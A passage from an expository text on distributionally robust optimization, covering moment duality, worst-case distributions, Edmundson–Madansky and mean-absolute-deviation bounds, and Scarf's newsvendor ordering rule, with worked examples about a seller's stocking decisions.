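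The adversary wants the highest point of this region directly above 100. The dual problem is to find the straight line that stays on or above the whole graph and is lowest at 100. If 100 is strictly between the lowest and highest possible demand, and the region has a finite height there, some line rests on the top of the region at 100, so the two heights are equal. If the mean is at one end of the range, the only line that touches there may be vertical, in which case no finite multipliers describe it.

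With several moments, a plane replaces the line. If the vector of known moments lies in the interior of the set of moment vectors that distributions on the support can have, the largest expected loss equals the smallest expected value of a majorant. This result is called strong duality. Keiiti Isii pioneered this approach to moment problems around 1960, Samuel Karlin and William Studden treated it in their 1966 book *Tchebycheff Systems*, and Shapiro's 2001 paper put it in the conic form used above.

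Kuhn and colleagues extend the condition to uncertain moments. They show that strong duality holds if the set of possible moment vectors is compact and convex, contains only attainable vectors, and includes at least one in the relative interior of the set of all attainable vectors. They also assume that no distribution with finite moments has an expected loss of minus infinity. The relative interior excludes the edges but allows the attainable set to be flat, as when one moment can be calculated from the others. Their proof treats the worst-case expectation as a function of the moments. This function is concave because mixing two distributions mixes both their moments and their expected losses. Inside its domain, a concave function equals the lower envelope of the planes that lie above it, though it can drop suddenly at the edge.

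Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call interior conditions tedious to verify and prone to misinterpretation, since the attainable moments seldom have a simple description. They propose Slater conditions instead, which require a point that strictly satisfies the nonlinear constraints. One can search for such a point by solving a convex problem. Whether a Slater condition holds depends on how the constraints are written. For example, x = 0 and x² ≤ 0 both describe the single point 0, but only x = 0 satisfies the condition.

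For the seller, a simpler result settles the matter. Shapiro shows that the two values agree, and that some distribution attains them, if

- the support is compact, such as a closed interval;
- the moment functions are continuous;
- the loss is upper semicontinuous, so that it takes the higher value at any jump;
- at least one distribution fits the facts.

Demand between 40 and 200 with a known mean, variance and mean absolute deviation meets all four conditions at every order.

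### Why a few points are enough

The rush and slump distributions each put all their weight on two values of demand. Worst-case distributions often have this form because the adversary can shift weight between points without changing the moments.

Suppose only the mean is known, and the adversary is considering demands of 40, 100 and 160 with probability 1/3 each. Moving probability from 100 to 40 and 160 in equal amounts changes neither the total probability nor the mean. The expected loss changes at a constant rate during this shift, so either the shift or its reverse leaves the loss at least as high. The adversary can continue in that direction until some probability reaches zero. The result is either an equal chance of 40 and 160, or a constant demand of 100.

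With n moment constraints, a shift of probability between points must preserve n + 1 equations, counting the one for total probability. Such a shift exists whenever more than n + 1 points have positive probability, so the adversary never needs more than n + 1 points.

This argument starts from a distribution on finitely many points, but demand might be continuous. By the Richter–Rogosinski theorem, given a measure and k functions with finite integrals under it, some measure on at most k points gives each function the same integral as the original measure does. Applying this to the constant 1, the n moment functions and the loss, we can replace any distribution in the ambiguity set with one on at most n + 2 points that has the same moments and expected loss. Shifting weight among these points then removes one more, leaving at most n + 1.

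*An Introduction to T-Systems* (2024) proves the theorem by induction on k. Each measure corresponds to a vector of k integrals, and these vectors form a convex cone. If a vector is in the interior of the cone, some combination of at most k single-point measures gives that vector, by Carathéodory's theorem. A vector on the boundary lies in a flat slice of the cone with at least one fewer dimension, where the induction hypothesis applies.

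Who should get the credit is less clear, and *Linear Operators on Polynomials and K-Positivity Preserver* (2026) says the literature on this is often misleading. Richter published the general result in 1957 and Rogosinski in 1958, both building on Rosenbloom's partial result from 1952. *The multidimensional truncated Moment Problem* (2018) suggests naming the theorem after all three, because the general version follows from Rosenbloom's by a simple rescaling.

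Duality also shows where a worst-case distribution puts its weight. Suppose a distribution P in the ambiguity set and a majorant have the same value. The expected gap between the majorant and the loss is then zero under P. Since the gap is never negative, P must put all its weight on points where the majorant touches the loss. This condition is called complementary slackness. Conversely, if a distribution in the ambiguity set puts all its weight on points where some majorant touches the loss, then that distribution is a worst case and no majorant has a lower value.

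### Guessing the touching points

Complementary slackness suggests a way to solve small problems by hand:

1. Guess where the majorant touches the loss.
2. Find the probabilities of those points from the moment equations.
3. Find the multipliers that make the majorant equal the loss there. If the loss is smooth at a touching point inside the support, the slopes must match as well.
4. Check that the probabilities are not negative, that the majorant is nowhere below the loss, and that the two values agree.

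Kuhn and colleagues solve a series of classical problems this way, including Scarf's, in which the majorant is a parabola.

Markov's inequality is the simplest example. Suppose a seller knows only that demand is never negative and has a mean of 100, and wants to know how likely it is to reach 250. The loss is 1 when demand z is at least 250 and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the probability that demand reaches 250. With one moment, it is enough to consider distributions on two points. A natural guess is that the worst-case distribution puts as much weight as possible on 250, the smallest demand with a loss of 1, and the rest on 0, which adds nothing to the mean.

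A mean of 100 requires 250 to have probability 0.4, leaving 0.6 for 0. The straight line that equals 0 at 0 and 1 at 250 is z/250. It is never negative on the support and is at least 1 from 250 onwards, so it is a majorant. Its cost is 100/250 = 0.4, the same as the probability under the guessed distribution. No distribution with these facts can do worse. In general, for a non-negative quantity with mean μ and a threshold t of at least μ,

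$$\Pr(Z\ge t)\le \frac{\mu}{t}.$$

A threshold below the mean gives no useful limit, since demand could always equal its mean and so always exceed the threshold. If the seller knows only that the mean lies between 88 and 112, the expected value of the same line is at most 112/250, so the limit rises to 0.448.

A wrong guess fails at the fourth step, but the two values can still agree, so the majorant must be checked over the whole support. With touching points at 50 and 250, for example, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the line through the two points is (z − 50)/200, whose expected value is 50/200 = 0.25. This matches the expected loss, as it must whenever the line equals the loss at every point of a distribution with the right moments. But the line is negative below 50, so it is not a majorant and 0.25 is not an upper bound.

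The same check shows why the support matters. If large product returns could make demand negative without limit, the line z/250 would fall below the loss somewhere, as would any other sloping line. The only majorants left would be constants of at least 1, so the mean alone would give no bound below 1 on the probability of demand reaching 250.

Restricting demand to a coarse list of values can also mislead, by leaving the adversary fewer choices and making a decision look safer than it is. If the list contains only multiples of 100, the adversary cannot put weight on 250 and must use 300, which gives a worst case of 1/3 instead of 0.4.

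The recipe also applies to the original seller, who knows all the facts, and an order of 85. The loss is −510 plus 10 times the shortfall, the amount by which demand falls below 85. The average amount by which demand falls below 100 is known to be 12, so a good guess for a majorant of the shortfall is a multiple of that amount. The multiple 0.75 gives

$$\max(85-z,0)\ \le\ 0.75\,\max(100-z,0)\qquad\text{for } 40\le z\le 200.$$

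The two sides are equal at 40, where both are 45, and at every demand of 100 or more, where both are zero. Between 40 and 100, the right side is larger. The average shortfall is therefore at most 0.75 × 12 = 9, and the average profit is at least 510 − 90 = 420. The slump distribution puts its weight on 40 and 115, where the two sides are equal, so it attains both bounds and is the worst case. The majorant has no squared-demand term, so knowing the standard deviation does not improve the guarantee at this order.

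A distribution on two points is rarely a believable description of demand, and Kuhn and colleagues describe how information about shape can exclude such cases. Suppose, in Markov's problem, that high demand is never more likely than low demand, so that the density does not rise anywhere above 0. Every such distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals from 0 to some θ. The adversary now chooses weights for these intervals instead of for points, and the majorant has to cover the loss only on average over each interval. The mean of the uniform distribution is θ/2 and its probability of reaching 250 is 1 − 250/θ when θ is at least 250. The majorant z/500 is enough, because

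$$\frac{\theta}{1000}-\Big(1-\frac{250}{\theta}\Big)=\frac{(\theta-500)^2}{1000\,\theta}\ \ge 0.$$

Its value is 100/500, so the limit drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The new worst case has no demand with probability 0.6 and demand spread evenly between 0 and 500 otherwise.

### When no distribution is the worst

Sometimes distributions can approach the worst-case expectation but none can attain it. Suppose we want the highest possible probability that a random variable Z with mean 0 and variance 1 equals 0. A distribution that puts probability 1/(2j²) on each of −j and j, and the rest on 0, has the required mean and variance, and Z equals 0 with probability 1 − 1/j². This probability approaches 1 as j grows, but it cannot equal 1 because Z would then have zero variance.

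There is no duality gap. The constant 1 is a majorant with dual objective value 1, which is the least upper bound on the expected loss. But it touches the loss only at 0, and no distribution on that one point has the required variance. The adversary can only approach the bound, by meeting the variance constraint with values so extreme that they need almost no probability.

A bounded support prevents this. If Z must lie between −10 and 10, the majorant 1 − z²/100 gives an upper bound of 0.99, which is attained by a distribution with weight 0.005 at each end and 0.99 at 0. Requiring a variance of at most 1 instead of exactly 1 also works, because the distribution that always gives 0 then belongs to the ambiguity set and is the worst case. Kuhn and colleagues show more generally that an upper limit on a moment such as the expected square keeps the ambiguity set compact even on an unbounded support,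 while a fixed value may not.

Replacing "at least" with "more than" can have the same effect. In Markov's problem, the probability that demand is more than 250 also has a least upper bound of 0.4, but the distribution on 0 and 250 no longer attains it, since demand of exactly 250 does not count. The adversary has to use a point slightly above 250, and the probability approaches 0.4 as that point moves down towards 250. This makes no difference to a guarantee unless 250 is also the highest possible demand. In that case the bound falls to zero, because demand can still reach 250 with probability 0.4 but cannot exceed it.

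### Gaps at the edge of the attainable moments

The primal and dual values can differ when the moments are on the boundary of what is attainable. Suppose that a leak from a tank cannot be negative and has a mean of 0. The probability of a leak is then 0. A majorant λ₀ + λ₁z must be at least 1 for every positive z, however small, so λ₀ must be at least 1. Because the mean is 0, the majorant's expected value is λ₀. The smallest dual value is therefore 1, which leaves a gap of 1, the largest possible for a probability.

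The duality gap arises because the primal value jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the mean rises above 0. If the mean were a millionth of a litre, a constant leak of that size would make the probability of a leak 1. The dual value at a mean of 0 is the limit of these worst cases as the mean falls to 0. When the mean is estimated from data, the dual value is arguably the better answer, since no data could distinguish a mean of 0 from one slightly above it. The gap disappears if the event is a leak of at least 0.01 litres, because the line 100z is then a majorant whose expected value is 0 when the mean is 0.

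Even without a gap, a cheapest majorant may fail to exist at the boundary. Let demand have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of exactly 0, and let the loss be the distance from 100. The expected loss is 0. For every positive c, the function

$$\frac{1}{4c}+c\,(z-100)^2$$

is a majorant with cost 1/(4c), which comes as close to 0 as one likes. But the multiplier c grows without limit, and no majorant costs exactly 0. Shapiro shows that the interior condition rules this out: when the worst-case expectation is finite, the dual problem has a solution and the best multipliers form a bounded set.

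### A worst case belongs to one decision

All these calculations hold the decision fixed. The worst-case distribution can change with the decision, so optimising against the worst case for one decision can lead to a very poor choice. Suppose a planner knows that demand is non-negative with a mean of 100. For a threshold of 250, the worst case puts probability 0.4 on a demand of 250 and the rest on 0. Demand never reaches 251 under that distribution, so a threshold of 251 looks safe. But in the worst case for 251, demand reaches the threshold with probability 100/251, which is still almost 0.4.

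The problem remains even if we start from the robust decision. The robust order of 100 has the same expected profit, 480, under every distribution in the seller's ambiguity set, so the rush distribution is a worst case for it. But the best order under the rush distribution is 85, which guarantees an expected profit of only 420.

The safe procedure is to choose the decision and the multipliers together:

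$$\min_{x,\lambda}\ \lambda_0+\sum_i\lambda_i m_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda_0+\sum_i\lambda_i f_i(z)\ge \ell(x,z)\ \text{ for every } z \text{ in the support.}$$

Each decision x then has its own majorant, and the decision-maker need not find a worst-case distribution at all.

In some problems, such as that of Delage's airline, which could plan its fleet with means alone, a single distribution is the worst for every decision. The airline's loss is concave in the uncertain quantities whatever the decision, so a linear function that touches the loss at the mean is a majorant. In Scarf's problem, where the mean and variance are known, the two points of the worst-case distribution move as the order changes.

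## Known mean and range

When a seller knows only the mean μ of demand and its range from a to b, the majorants in the dual problem are straight lines, and the optimal one has the lowest value at μ. The shape of the loss determines the optimal line, and the worst-case distribution puts all its probability on points where this line touches the loss.

The shape of the loss determines which line this is, and the points where the line touches the loss give the worst-case distribution.

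### Concave losses

For a concave loss, such as that of Delage's airline, a line that touches the loss at μ is a majorant. Its height at μ is ℓ(μ), and a distribution with all its weight on μ has the same expected loss, so no distribution can do worse:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)]\le \ell(\mu).$$

This is Jensen's inequality, which dates from 1906. Flexibility therefore adds no value to a guarantee based only on the mean and range. Suppose the seller holds 100 units, and a supplier offers, for a fee of 50, the right to buy more at 4 each after demand is known. The right earns 6 for each unit of demand above 100, so the loss from accepting is 50 − 6 max(z − 100, 0), which is concave. In the worst case, demand is always 100 and the seller loses the fee. A seller who also knows that the mean absolute deviation is 24 can count on an average excess of 12 units, worth 72, and should accept.

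### Convex losses

The newsvendor's own loss is convex in demand. It falls by 10 with each extra customer until the stock runs out, and then stays level. A convex function never rises above the chord that joins its values at a and b, so the chord is a majorant. Its height at μ is

$$\frac{b-\mu}{b-a}\,\ell(a)+\frac{\mu-a}{b-a}\,\ell(b).$$

The two fractions are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities for a and b. The resulting distribution has mean μ and its expected loss equals this height, so it is a worst case. For the seller, it puts probability 0.625 on a demand of 40 and 0.375 on a demand of 200. This distribution also had the largest possible variance and mean absolute deviation in the earlier feasibility tests.

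Edmundson published this bound in 1956, and Madansky extended it to several random variables in *Bounds on the Expectation of a Convex Function* (1959). It is now called the Edmundson–Madansky bound.

### Other losses and the concave envelope

For a loss that is neither convex nor concave, the worst-case expectation is the height at μ of the loss's concave envelope, the lowest concave function that lies on or above the loss. This follows from the previous section because the envelope is the upper edge of the convex hull of the loss's graph. Among the lines that lie on or above the loss, the one with the lowest value at μ touches the envelope there.

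If the loss equals its envelope at μ, a constant demand of μ is a worst case. Otherwise, the envelope near μ is a straight line that touches the loss at one point on each side of μ, provided the loss takes its higher value at any jump. The distribution on those two points with mean μ is then a worst case.

Suppose the seller promises to pay compensation of 5 for each unit of demand above 120, up to a total of 200. The payment reaches this cap at a demand of 160. The envelope is a straight line from 0 at a demand of 40 to 200 at a demand of 160, so its height at the mean demand of 100 is 100. This is the worst-case expected payment, and it occurs when demand is 40 or 160 with equal probability. The endpoint weights would give an expected payment of only 0.375 × 200 = 75.

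The payment is convex from 40 to 160 and from 160 to 200. Within each piece, moving probability to the ends without changing the mean never lowers the expected loss, so the adversary needs only 40, 160 and 200. Jitka Dupačová's article *Stochastic Programming* mentions this extension to piecewise convex losses. *A convex analysis approach to tight expectation inequalities* (2021) applies the same geometry to random vectors and several known expectations, with a hyperplane in place of the line. Pricing problems also have piecewise convex losses, since a small change in what a buyer will pay can lose the sale.

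### One worst case for every decision

If the seller lowers the cap on compensation to 100, the upper point of the worst case moves from 160 to 140, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The worst case for a convex loss never moves in this way. Its two points and their weights depend only on a, b and μ. If the loss is convex in the uncertain quantity for every decision x, the whole robust problem becomes

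$$\min_{x\in X}\ \frac{b-\mu}{b-a}\,\ell(x,a)+\frac{\mu-a}{b-a}\,\ell(x,b).$$

This is an ordinary stochastic programme with two scenarios. Optimising against a worst-case distribution gave a poor order in the previous section, but it is safe here because every decision has the same worst-case distribution. Dupačová warns that one shared by all decisions "appears only exceptionally" in minimax problems.

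The two bounds are also useful to someone who knows the distribution but finds it too complicated to compute with. For a loss that is convex in Z, they limit the best achievable expected loss under any distribution P with the given mean and range:

$$\min_x \ell(x,\mu)\ \le\ \min_x \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]\ \le\ \min_x\left\{\frac{b-\mu}{b-a}\,\ell(x,a)+\frac{\mu-a}{b-a}\,\ell(x,b)\right\}.$$

At a unit cost of 4, a seller who knew the distribution would have an expected profit between 240 and 600. Huang, Ziemba and Ben-Tal (1977) showed how to narrow such gaps by applying the bounds to smaller and smaller parts of the range. For example, the expected square of a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and the bounds for the whole interval are 0.25 and 0.5. Applying the bounds to each half and averaging gives 0.3125 and 0.375, which shrinks the gap to a quarter of its original size.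 The method needs the probability and mean of each part, so it suits a known distribution better than an unknown one.

### The newsvendor orders the minimum or the maximum

For an order q between 40 and 200 at unit cost c, the seller's guarantee is

$$10\,(0.625\times 40+0.375\,q)-cq \;=\; 250+(3.75-c)\,q.$$

This is linear in q, so the best order is at one end of the range. At a cost of 4, each extra unit lowers the guarantee by 0.25. The seller buys 40 units and guarantees a profit of 240, the same as with the range alone, so knowing the mean adds nothing. At a cost of 3, each extra unit raises the guarantee by 0.75. The seller buys 200 units and guarantees 400, against 280 from the range alone. In general, the seller buys b units if

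$$\frac{c}{p}<\frac{\mu-a}{b-a},$$

and a units if the inequality is reversed.

Under the worst-case distribution, units 41 to 200 all sell only when demand is 200, so either all of them are worth buying or none are. The order therefore drops from 200 units at a cost of 3.74 to 40 units at a cost of 3.76, though the guarantee falls only from 252 to 249.6.

For each of the two extreme orders, expected profit is the same under every distribution in the ambiguity set. With 40 units the seller always sells everything, and with 200 units the seller always meets all demand and so sells 100 on average. The rule avoids the orders in between because their expected profit depends on how spread out demand is, which the seller has not specified. At a cost of 3, avoiding this uncertainty leaves an average of 100 units unsold.

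An all-or-nothing order is thus a sign that the seller should look for another fact about demand before buying. The mean absolute deviation is a natural choice, because it is 75 under the worst-case distribution, and anyone with a few weeks of sales records could probably say whether that is realistic.

### Adding the mean absolute deviation

Aharon Ben-Tal and Eithan Hochman solved the problem with a known mean absolute deviation in *More bounds on the expectation of a convex function* (1972). The majorant may now have a kink at the mean:

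$$\lambda_0+\lambda_1 z+\lambda_2\,|z-\mu|.$$

For a convex loss, some choice of multipliers makes this function equal the loss at a, μ and b. The function then consists of two chords, one from a to μ and one from μ to b, and the loss lies on or below them. The worst-case distribution must put its weight on these three points.

The weights follow from the fact that the average shortfall below the mean and the average excess above it are each half the mean absolute deviation δ. Only the point a contributes to the shortfall, and only b contributes to the excess, so

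$$w_a=\frac{\delta}{2(\mu-a)},\qquad w_b=\frac{\delta}{2(b-\mu)},\qquad w_\mu=1-w_a-w_b.$$

With δ = 24, the weights are 0.2 on 40, 0.68 on 100 and 0.12 on 200. These weights do not depend on the order quantity, so the robust problem becomes an ordinary problem with three scenarios. If δ were 75, its largest possible value, the weight on the mean would be zero, which gives the Edmundson–Madansky distribution.

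Each unit from the 41st to the 100th now sells with probability 0.8, and each later unit with probability 0.12. At a price of 10, the earlier units are worth buying at a cost below 8, and the later ones only below 1.2. At a cost of 4, the seller orders 100 units, with a guarantee of 480. The next table gives the robust order and its guarantee at several costs.

| Unit cost | Range only | Range and mean | Range, mean and mean absolute deviation |
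|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 units, 360 | 200 units, 800 | 200 units, 800 |
| 3 | 40 units, 280 | 200 units, 400 | 100 units, 580 |
| 4 | 40 units, 240 | 40 units, 240 | 100 units, 480 |
| 9 | 40 units, 40 | 40 units, 40 | 40 units, 40 |

The extra fact has no value when stock is very cheap or very expensive, but at a cost of 4 it doubles the guarantee.

Boonstra, van Eekelen and van Leeuwaarden (2023) prove in *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* that the robust order is always the lowest, mean or highest demand, except at the exact costs where the seller is indifferent. If the variance is known, the robust order changes smoothly with cost, because the points of the worst-case distribution move with the order.

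They also work out the most favourable distribution, for which the seller also needs to know the probability β that demand is at least its mean. Demand is then μ + δ/(2β) with probability β and μ − δ/(2(1 − β)) otherwise. For β = 0.2 these values are 160 and 85, which gives the rush distribution from the beginning. A seller who knows this β and orders 85 units has an expected profit between 420 and 510.

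For many years the variance was the usual measure of spread in this field. *Robust optimization with ambiguous stochastic constraints under mean and dispersion information*, by Postek, Ben-Tal and colleagues, uses the mean absolute deviation instead so that it can apply the 1972 bounds.

### Several products under one budget

With several products, the total loss is often the sum of one loss per product. The expected total loss is then the sum of the expected losses, regardless of how the demands depend on each other, so the seller can use the three-point distribution for each product separately.

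Suppose the seller stocks two products, A, which costs 4, and B, which costs 3. Both sell for 10, and demand for each has the usual mean, range and mean absolute deviation. Within each block of stock, every unit adds the same amount to the guarantee.

| Block of stock | Added guarantee per unit | Added guarantee per unit of money |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 of B | 7 | 2.33 |
| Next 60 of B | 5 | 1.67 |
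| First 40 of A | 6 | 1.50 |
| Next 60 of A | 4 | 1.00 |

The seller buys the blocks in this order until the money runs out. A budget of 500 pays for 100 units of B and 50 of A, with a guarantee of 580 + 280 = 860. A larger budget only adds to these purchases, a property that Boonstra and colleagues call budget consistency. When the seller knows variances instead, they generally have to recalculate the orders for each budget.

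Boonstra and colleagues tested the rule on 25 products under nine demand distributions, measuring the cost of lost sales and leftover stock. With low profit margins, the rule's cost was at most about 23% above that of a seller who knew the distributions, and usually within a few per cent. A rule based on the mean and range alone did considerably worse. With high margins, the rule performed well on tight budgets, but its extra cost grew quickly as the budget approached what an informed seller would want to spend. All nine distributions were smooth, such as the uniform and triangular, so the tests provide little evidence about how the rule performs when demand has occasional rushes.

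### Losses that depend on several quantities at once

Often the loss is not a sum of one-dimensional terms, for example when a firm can ship stock between shops or assembles several products from shared parts. How far the one-dimensional results still apply depends mainly on the shape of the support.

The easiest shape is a simplex, which is a triangle in two dimensions and has d + 1 corners in d dimensions. A linear function that matches a convex loss at the corners is a majorant, so some worst-case distribution puts all its probability on the corners. Each point of a simplex is a weighted average of its corners in only one way, so the mean determines their probabilities. Suppose exactly 300 customers will each choose one of three products, and the mean demands are 150, 90 and 60. The possible demands form a triangle whose corners are the cases in which everyone wants the same product. In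 the worst case, all 300 customers want the first product with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.3 or the third with probability 0.2. As on an interval, the same distribution is worst for every decision.

A similar result covers losses that are convex in some quantities, W, and concave in others, V. Kuhn and colleagues treat the case in which W lies in a simplex and the decision-maker knows the means of W and V and their expected products. The worst-case distribution puts W on the corners of the simplex, with the usual weights, and at each corner gives V a single value determined by the expected products. This distribution is called the upper barycentric approximation when it is used to approximate a problem whose distribution is known.

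For example, suppose the market sets the selling price, which has a mean of 10, and the expected product of price and demand is 970. The product would be 1,000 if price and demand were uncorrelated, so the price tends to be lower when demand is high. The seller's loss is convex in demand and linear, hence also concave, in price. The worst case pairs a demand of 40 with a price of (200 × 10 − 970)/100 = 10.3, and a demand of 200 with a price of (970 − 40 × 10)/60 = 9.5. At a cost of 3, the seller still buys 200 units, but the guarantee falls from 400 to 370.

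#### Boxes

If each quantity has its own range, the support is a box with 2^d corners, where d is the number of quantities. For a convex loss, some worst-case distribution still puts all its probability on the corners, and Dupačová finds those probabilities with a linear programme that has one variable for each corner. Twenty products require 1,048,576 variables, and the programme soon becomes unmanageable as more are added.

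The means also no longer fix the probabilities. Let demand at each of two shops have a mean of 100 and a range of 40 to 200. If the loss is a convex function of total demand, the worst case has both shops at 40 with probability 0.625 and both at 200 with probability 0.375. If the loss is instead the absolute difference between the two demands, because the firm has to move stock between the shops, that distribution gives a loss of zero. The worst case then has the first shop at 200 and the second at 40 with probability 0.375, the reverse with probability 0.375, and both at 40 otherwise, which gives an expected difference of 120. A decision that changes the loss can therefore change the worst-case distribution.

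A loss that is the largest of a few linear functions avoids the explosion. The majorant has to lie above each function, and on a box the seller can check this separately for each quantity. *RobustOPT* (2026), which describes a system for people and AI to set up robust problems together, uses this separation when means and mean absolute deviations are known. Each quantity then needs checking only at its mean and the two ends of its range. With 20 products and two linear functions, that is 2 × 20 × 3 = 120 values. But the cost of a problem with later decisions, such as how to ship stock, can have an enormous number of linear pieces.

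#### Independent quantities

If the quantities are independent, the weights are again fixed. Averaging the loss over all but one of the quantities gives a convex function of the remaining one, so replacing that quantity's distribution with its endpoint or three-point distribution never lowers the expected loss. Doing this for each quantity in turn gives a worst case in which the quantities are independent and each follows its own one-dimensional worst-case distribution.

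The formula is explicit but long. With three points for each quantity, 10 independent quantities have 59,049 combinations, and 20 have about 3.5 billion. Computing the expected loss is hard in general, though Kuhn and colleagues note that it is manageable for a class of exponential losses. Frauendorfer (1988) extended the Edmundson–Madansky bound to dependent quantities. On a box, this extension requires expected products as well as means. For two shops, the means and the expected product of the two demands fix the weights of all four corners, but three shops need four expected products, and four shops need eleven.

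An early use of independence appears in *On minimax solutions of stochastic linear programming problems* (1966) by Žáčková, who later published as Dupačová. A planner faces m uncertain limits with known means and ranges, and incurs a penalty proportional to each violation. Under the endpoint distributions, each limit is certainly met, certainly broken, or broken only at its lower value. Žáčková wrote one linear constraint for each combination of these cases, up to 3^m in all, which gave an ordinary linear programme. Because the total penalty is a sum, giving each term its own variable would keep the programme small.

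Independence is a strong assumption, and it is dangerous if high demands tend to coincide. In the two-shop example, the probability that both shops face a demand of 200 is 0.14 if their demands are independent, but 0.375 if their demands move together.

#### Supermodular losses

For some losses the worst kind of dependence is easy to identify. A function f is supermodular if, for any two points w and w′,

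$$f(w)+f(w')\le f(w\wedge w')+f(w\vee w'),$$

where w ∧ w′ takes the smaller value in each coordinate and w ∨ w′ takes the larger. Roughly, an increase in one quantity does more harm when the others are already high. A convex function of total demand is an example.

*Supermodularity in Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Qi and Zhang, 2019) assumes that each uncertain quantity has a known range and mean, and an upper limit on its mean absolute deviation. For the costs the paper studies, some worst case gives each quantity its usual three-point distribution, even without independence. If the cost is also supermodular in the uncertain quantities, the adversary can take any two points w and w′, neither at least as high as the other in every coordinate, and move equal probability from them to their coordinatewise minimum w ∧ w′ and maximum w ∨ w′. This preserves each quantity's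 own distribution and does not lower the expected cost. Repeating it leaves a chain of points, each at least as high as the last in every coordinate, and only one such chain fits the three-point distributions.

The chain starts with every quantity at its lowest value, and each quantity rises to its next value when the probability of its current value is used up. In an example with two products, product A has the seller's usual demand, and demand for product B ranges from 20 to 100, with a mean of 50 and a mean absolute deviation of 15. The three-point weights for product B are then 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15.

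| Demand for A | Demand for B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.12 |

With n quantities, the chain has at most 2n + 1 points, so 20 products need at most 41 scenarios instead of 3.5 billion. The chain is the same for every first-stage decision. Long and colleagues apply the result to stocking several products, locating facilities and scheduling appointments. They also give a test for whether a linear second-stage problem has the required property.

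*Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2009) found a similar chain for events that either happen or do not. If three customers order with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, then in the worst case all three order with probability 0.3, only the first two with 0.3, only the first with 0.3, and nobody with 0.1. For supermodular costs, the gap between this worst case and the independent case can grow exponentially with the number of events.

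Long and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to assume demands always rise together. They let the planner specify separate information for different scenarios, such as a cold summer and a hot one, which also permits negative correlation. Even a short chain can have too many points to handle easily. *Distributionally Robust Optimization Approaches for a Stochastic Mobile Facility Fleet Sizing* (2020) considers vehicles that serve many places over many periods. Even if the cost were supermodular, the worst-case distributions in its two examples would have 801 and 1,201 points. The paper predicts that this would be too many to handle easily, since even small sets of scenarios had proved difficult.

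## Known mean and variance: Scarf's ordering rule

Scarf's seller knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand, but not its mean absolute deviation or, at first, its range. In the last section, the same distribution was the worst case for every order quantity. With a known variance, the worst-case distribution still has only two points, but their locations depend on the order quantity.

Sales equal demand minus unmet demand, so the expected profit from an order of q is

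$$p\mu-cq-p\,\mathbb{E}\max(Z-q,0).$$

The adversary can change only the last term. The task is therefore to find the largest expected unmet demand.

### The largest expected unmet demand

Unmet demand is zero up to q and then rises one for one with demand. Since the seller knows the expected values of Z and Z², the majorant is a parabola. Suppose it touches the flat part of the loss at q − r and the sloping part at q + r, for some positive r. The parabola that does so is

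$$g(z)=\frac{(z-q+r)^2}{4r}.$$

It is never negative, and it never falls below the sloping line either, because

$$g(z)-(z-q)=\frac{(z-q-r)^2}{4r}\ \ge 0.$$

So g is a majorant for every r, and its expected value is

$$\frac{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}{4r}+\frac r4-\frac{q-\mu}{2}.$$

This is smallest when r = √(σ² + (q − μ)²), which gives Scarf's bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\max(Z-q,0)\ \le\ \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}-(q-\mu)\Big).$$

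The worst-case distribution puts its weight on the two touching points:

$$q-r\ \text{ with probability }\ \tfrac12\Big(1+\frac{q-\mu}{r}\Big),\qquad q+r\ \text{ with probability }\ \tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{q-\mu}{r}\Big).$$

This two-point distribution has mean q − (q − μ) = μ. Both points are at distance r from q, so its variance is r² − (q − μ)² = σ². It therefore belongs to the ambiguity set, and its expected unmet demand equals the bound.

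| Order | Lower demand | Upper demand | Expected unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10, probability 0.1 | 110, probability 0.9 | 45 |
| 100 | 70, probability 0.5 | 130, probability 0.5 | 15 |
| 140 | 90, probability 0.9 | 190, probability 0.1 | 5 |

Gallego and Moon found a much shorter proof of Scarf's rule, which they published in *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993). Unmet demand is half the sum of |Z − q| and Z − q. The expected value of Z − q is μ − q, and an average distance never exceeds the square root of the average squared distance, so

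$$\mathbb{E}|Z-q|\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}(Z-q)^2}=\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}.$$

Adding the two and halving gives the bound. The inequality holds with equality only if demand is always the same distance from q, so the worst case has two points, one on each side of the order. Gallego and Moon also extended the rule to sellers who can buy again later, pay a fixed charge per order, receive an unpredictable share of what they order, or stock several items that share a limited resource.

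### The best order

As the order grows, the bound on unmet demand falls at a rate equal to the probability of the upper point. One more unit therefore adds p times that probability to the guarantee and costs c. The seller should keep adding units until the upper point has probability c/p, or 1 − η, where η is the critical ratio. This means that (q − μ)/r = 2η − 1, and solving for q gives Scarf's rule:

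$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}.$$

With η = 0.6, the seller orders 106.1 units. The worst-case distribution puts probability 0.6 on a demand of 75.5 and 0.4 on 136.7. Every order between those two values then gives an expected profit of 453, so the seller would gain nothing by learning this distribution before ordering.

A seller who knew the distribution would order its 60% quantile. The two points, 75.5 and 136.7, are also the limits on this quantile across all distributions with the known mean and variance. These limits follow from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how much probability can lie far to one side of the mean. The robust order is exactly halfway between them.

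The guarantee also has a simple formula:

$$(p-c)\mu-\sigma\sqrt{c(p-c)}.$$

Du, Han and Zuluaga (2012), in *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model*, credit Scarf with interpreting the two terms of the seller's guarantee. The first, here 600, is the profit if demand always equalled its mean. The second, here 147, is the loss from incomplete information about demand. A one-unit fall in the mean lowers the guarantee by 6, and a one-unit rise in the standard deviation lowers it by 4.9.

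### Comparison with normal demand

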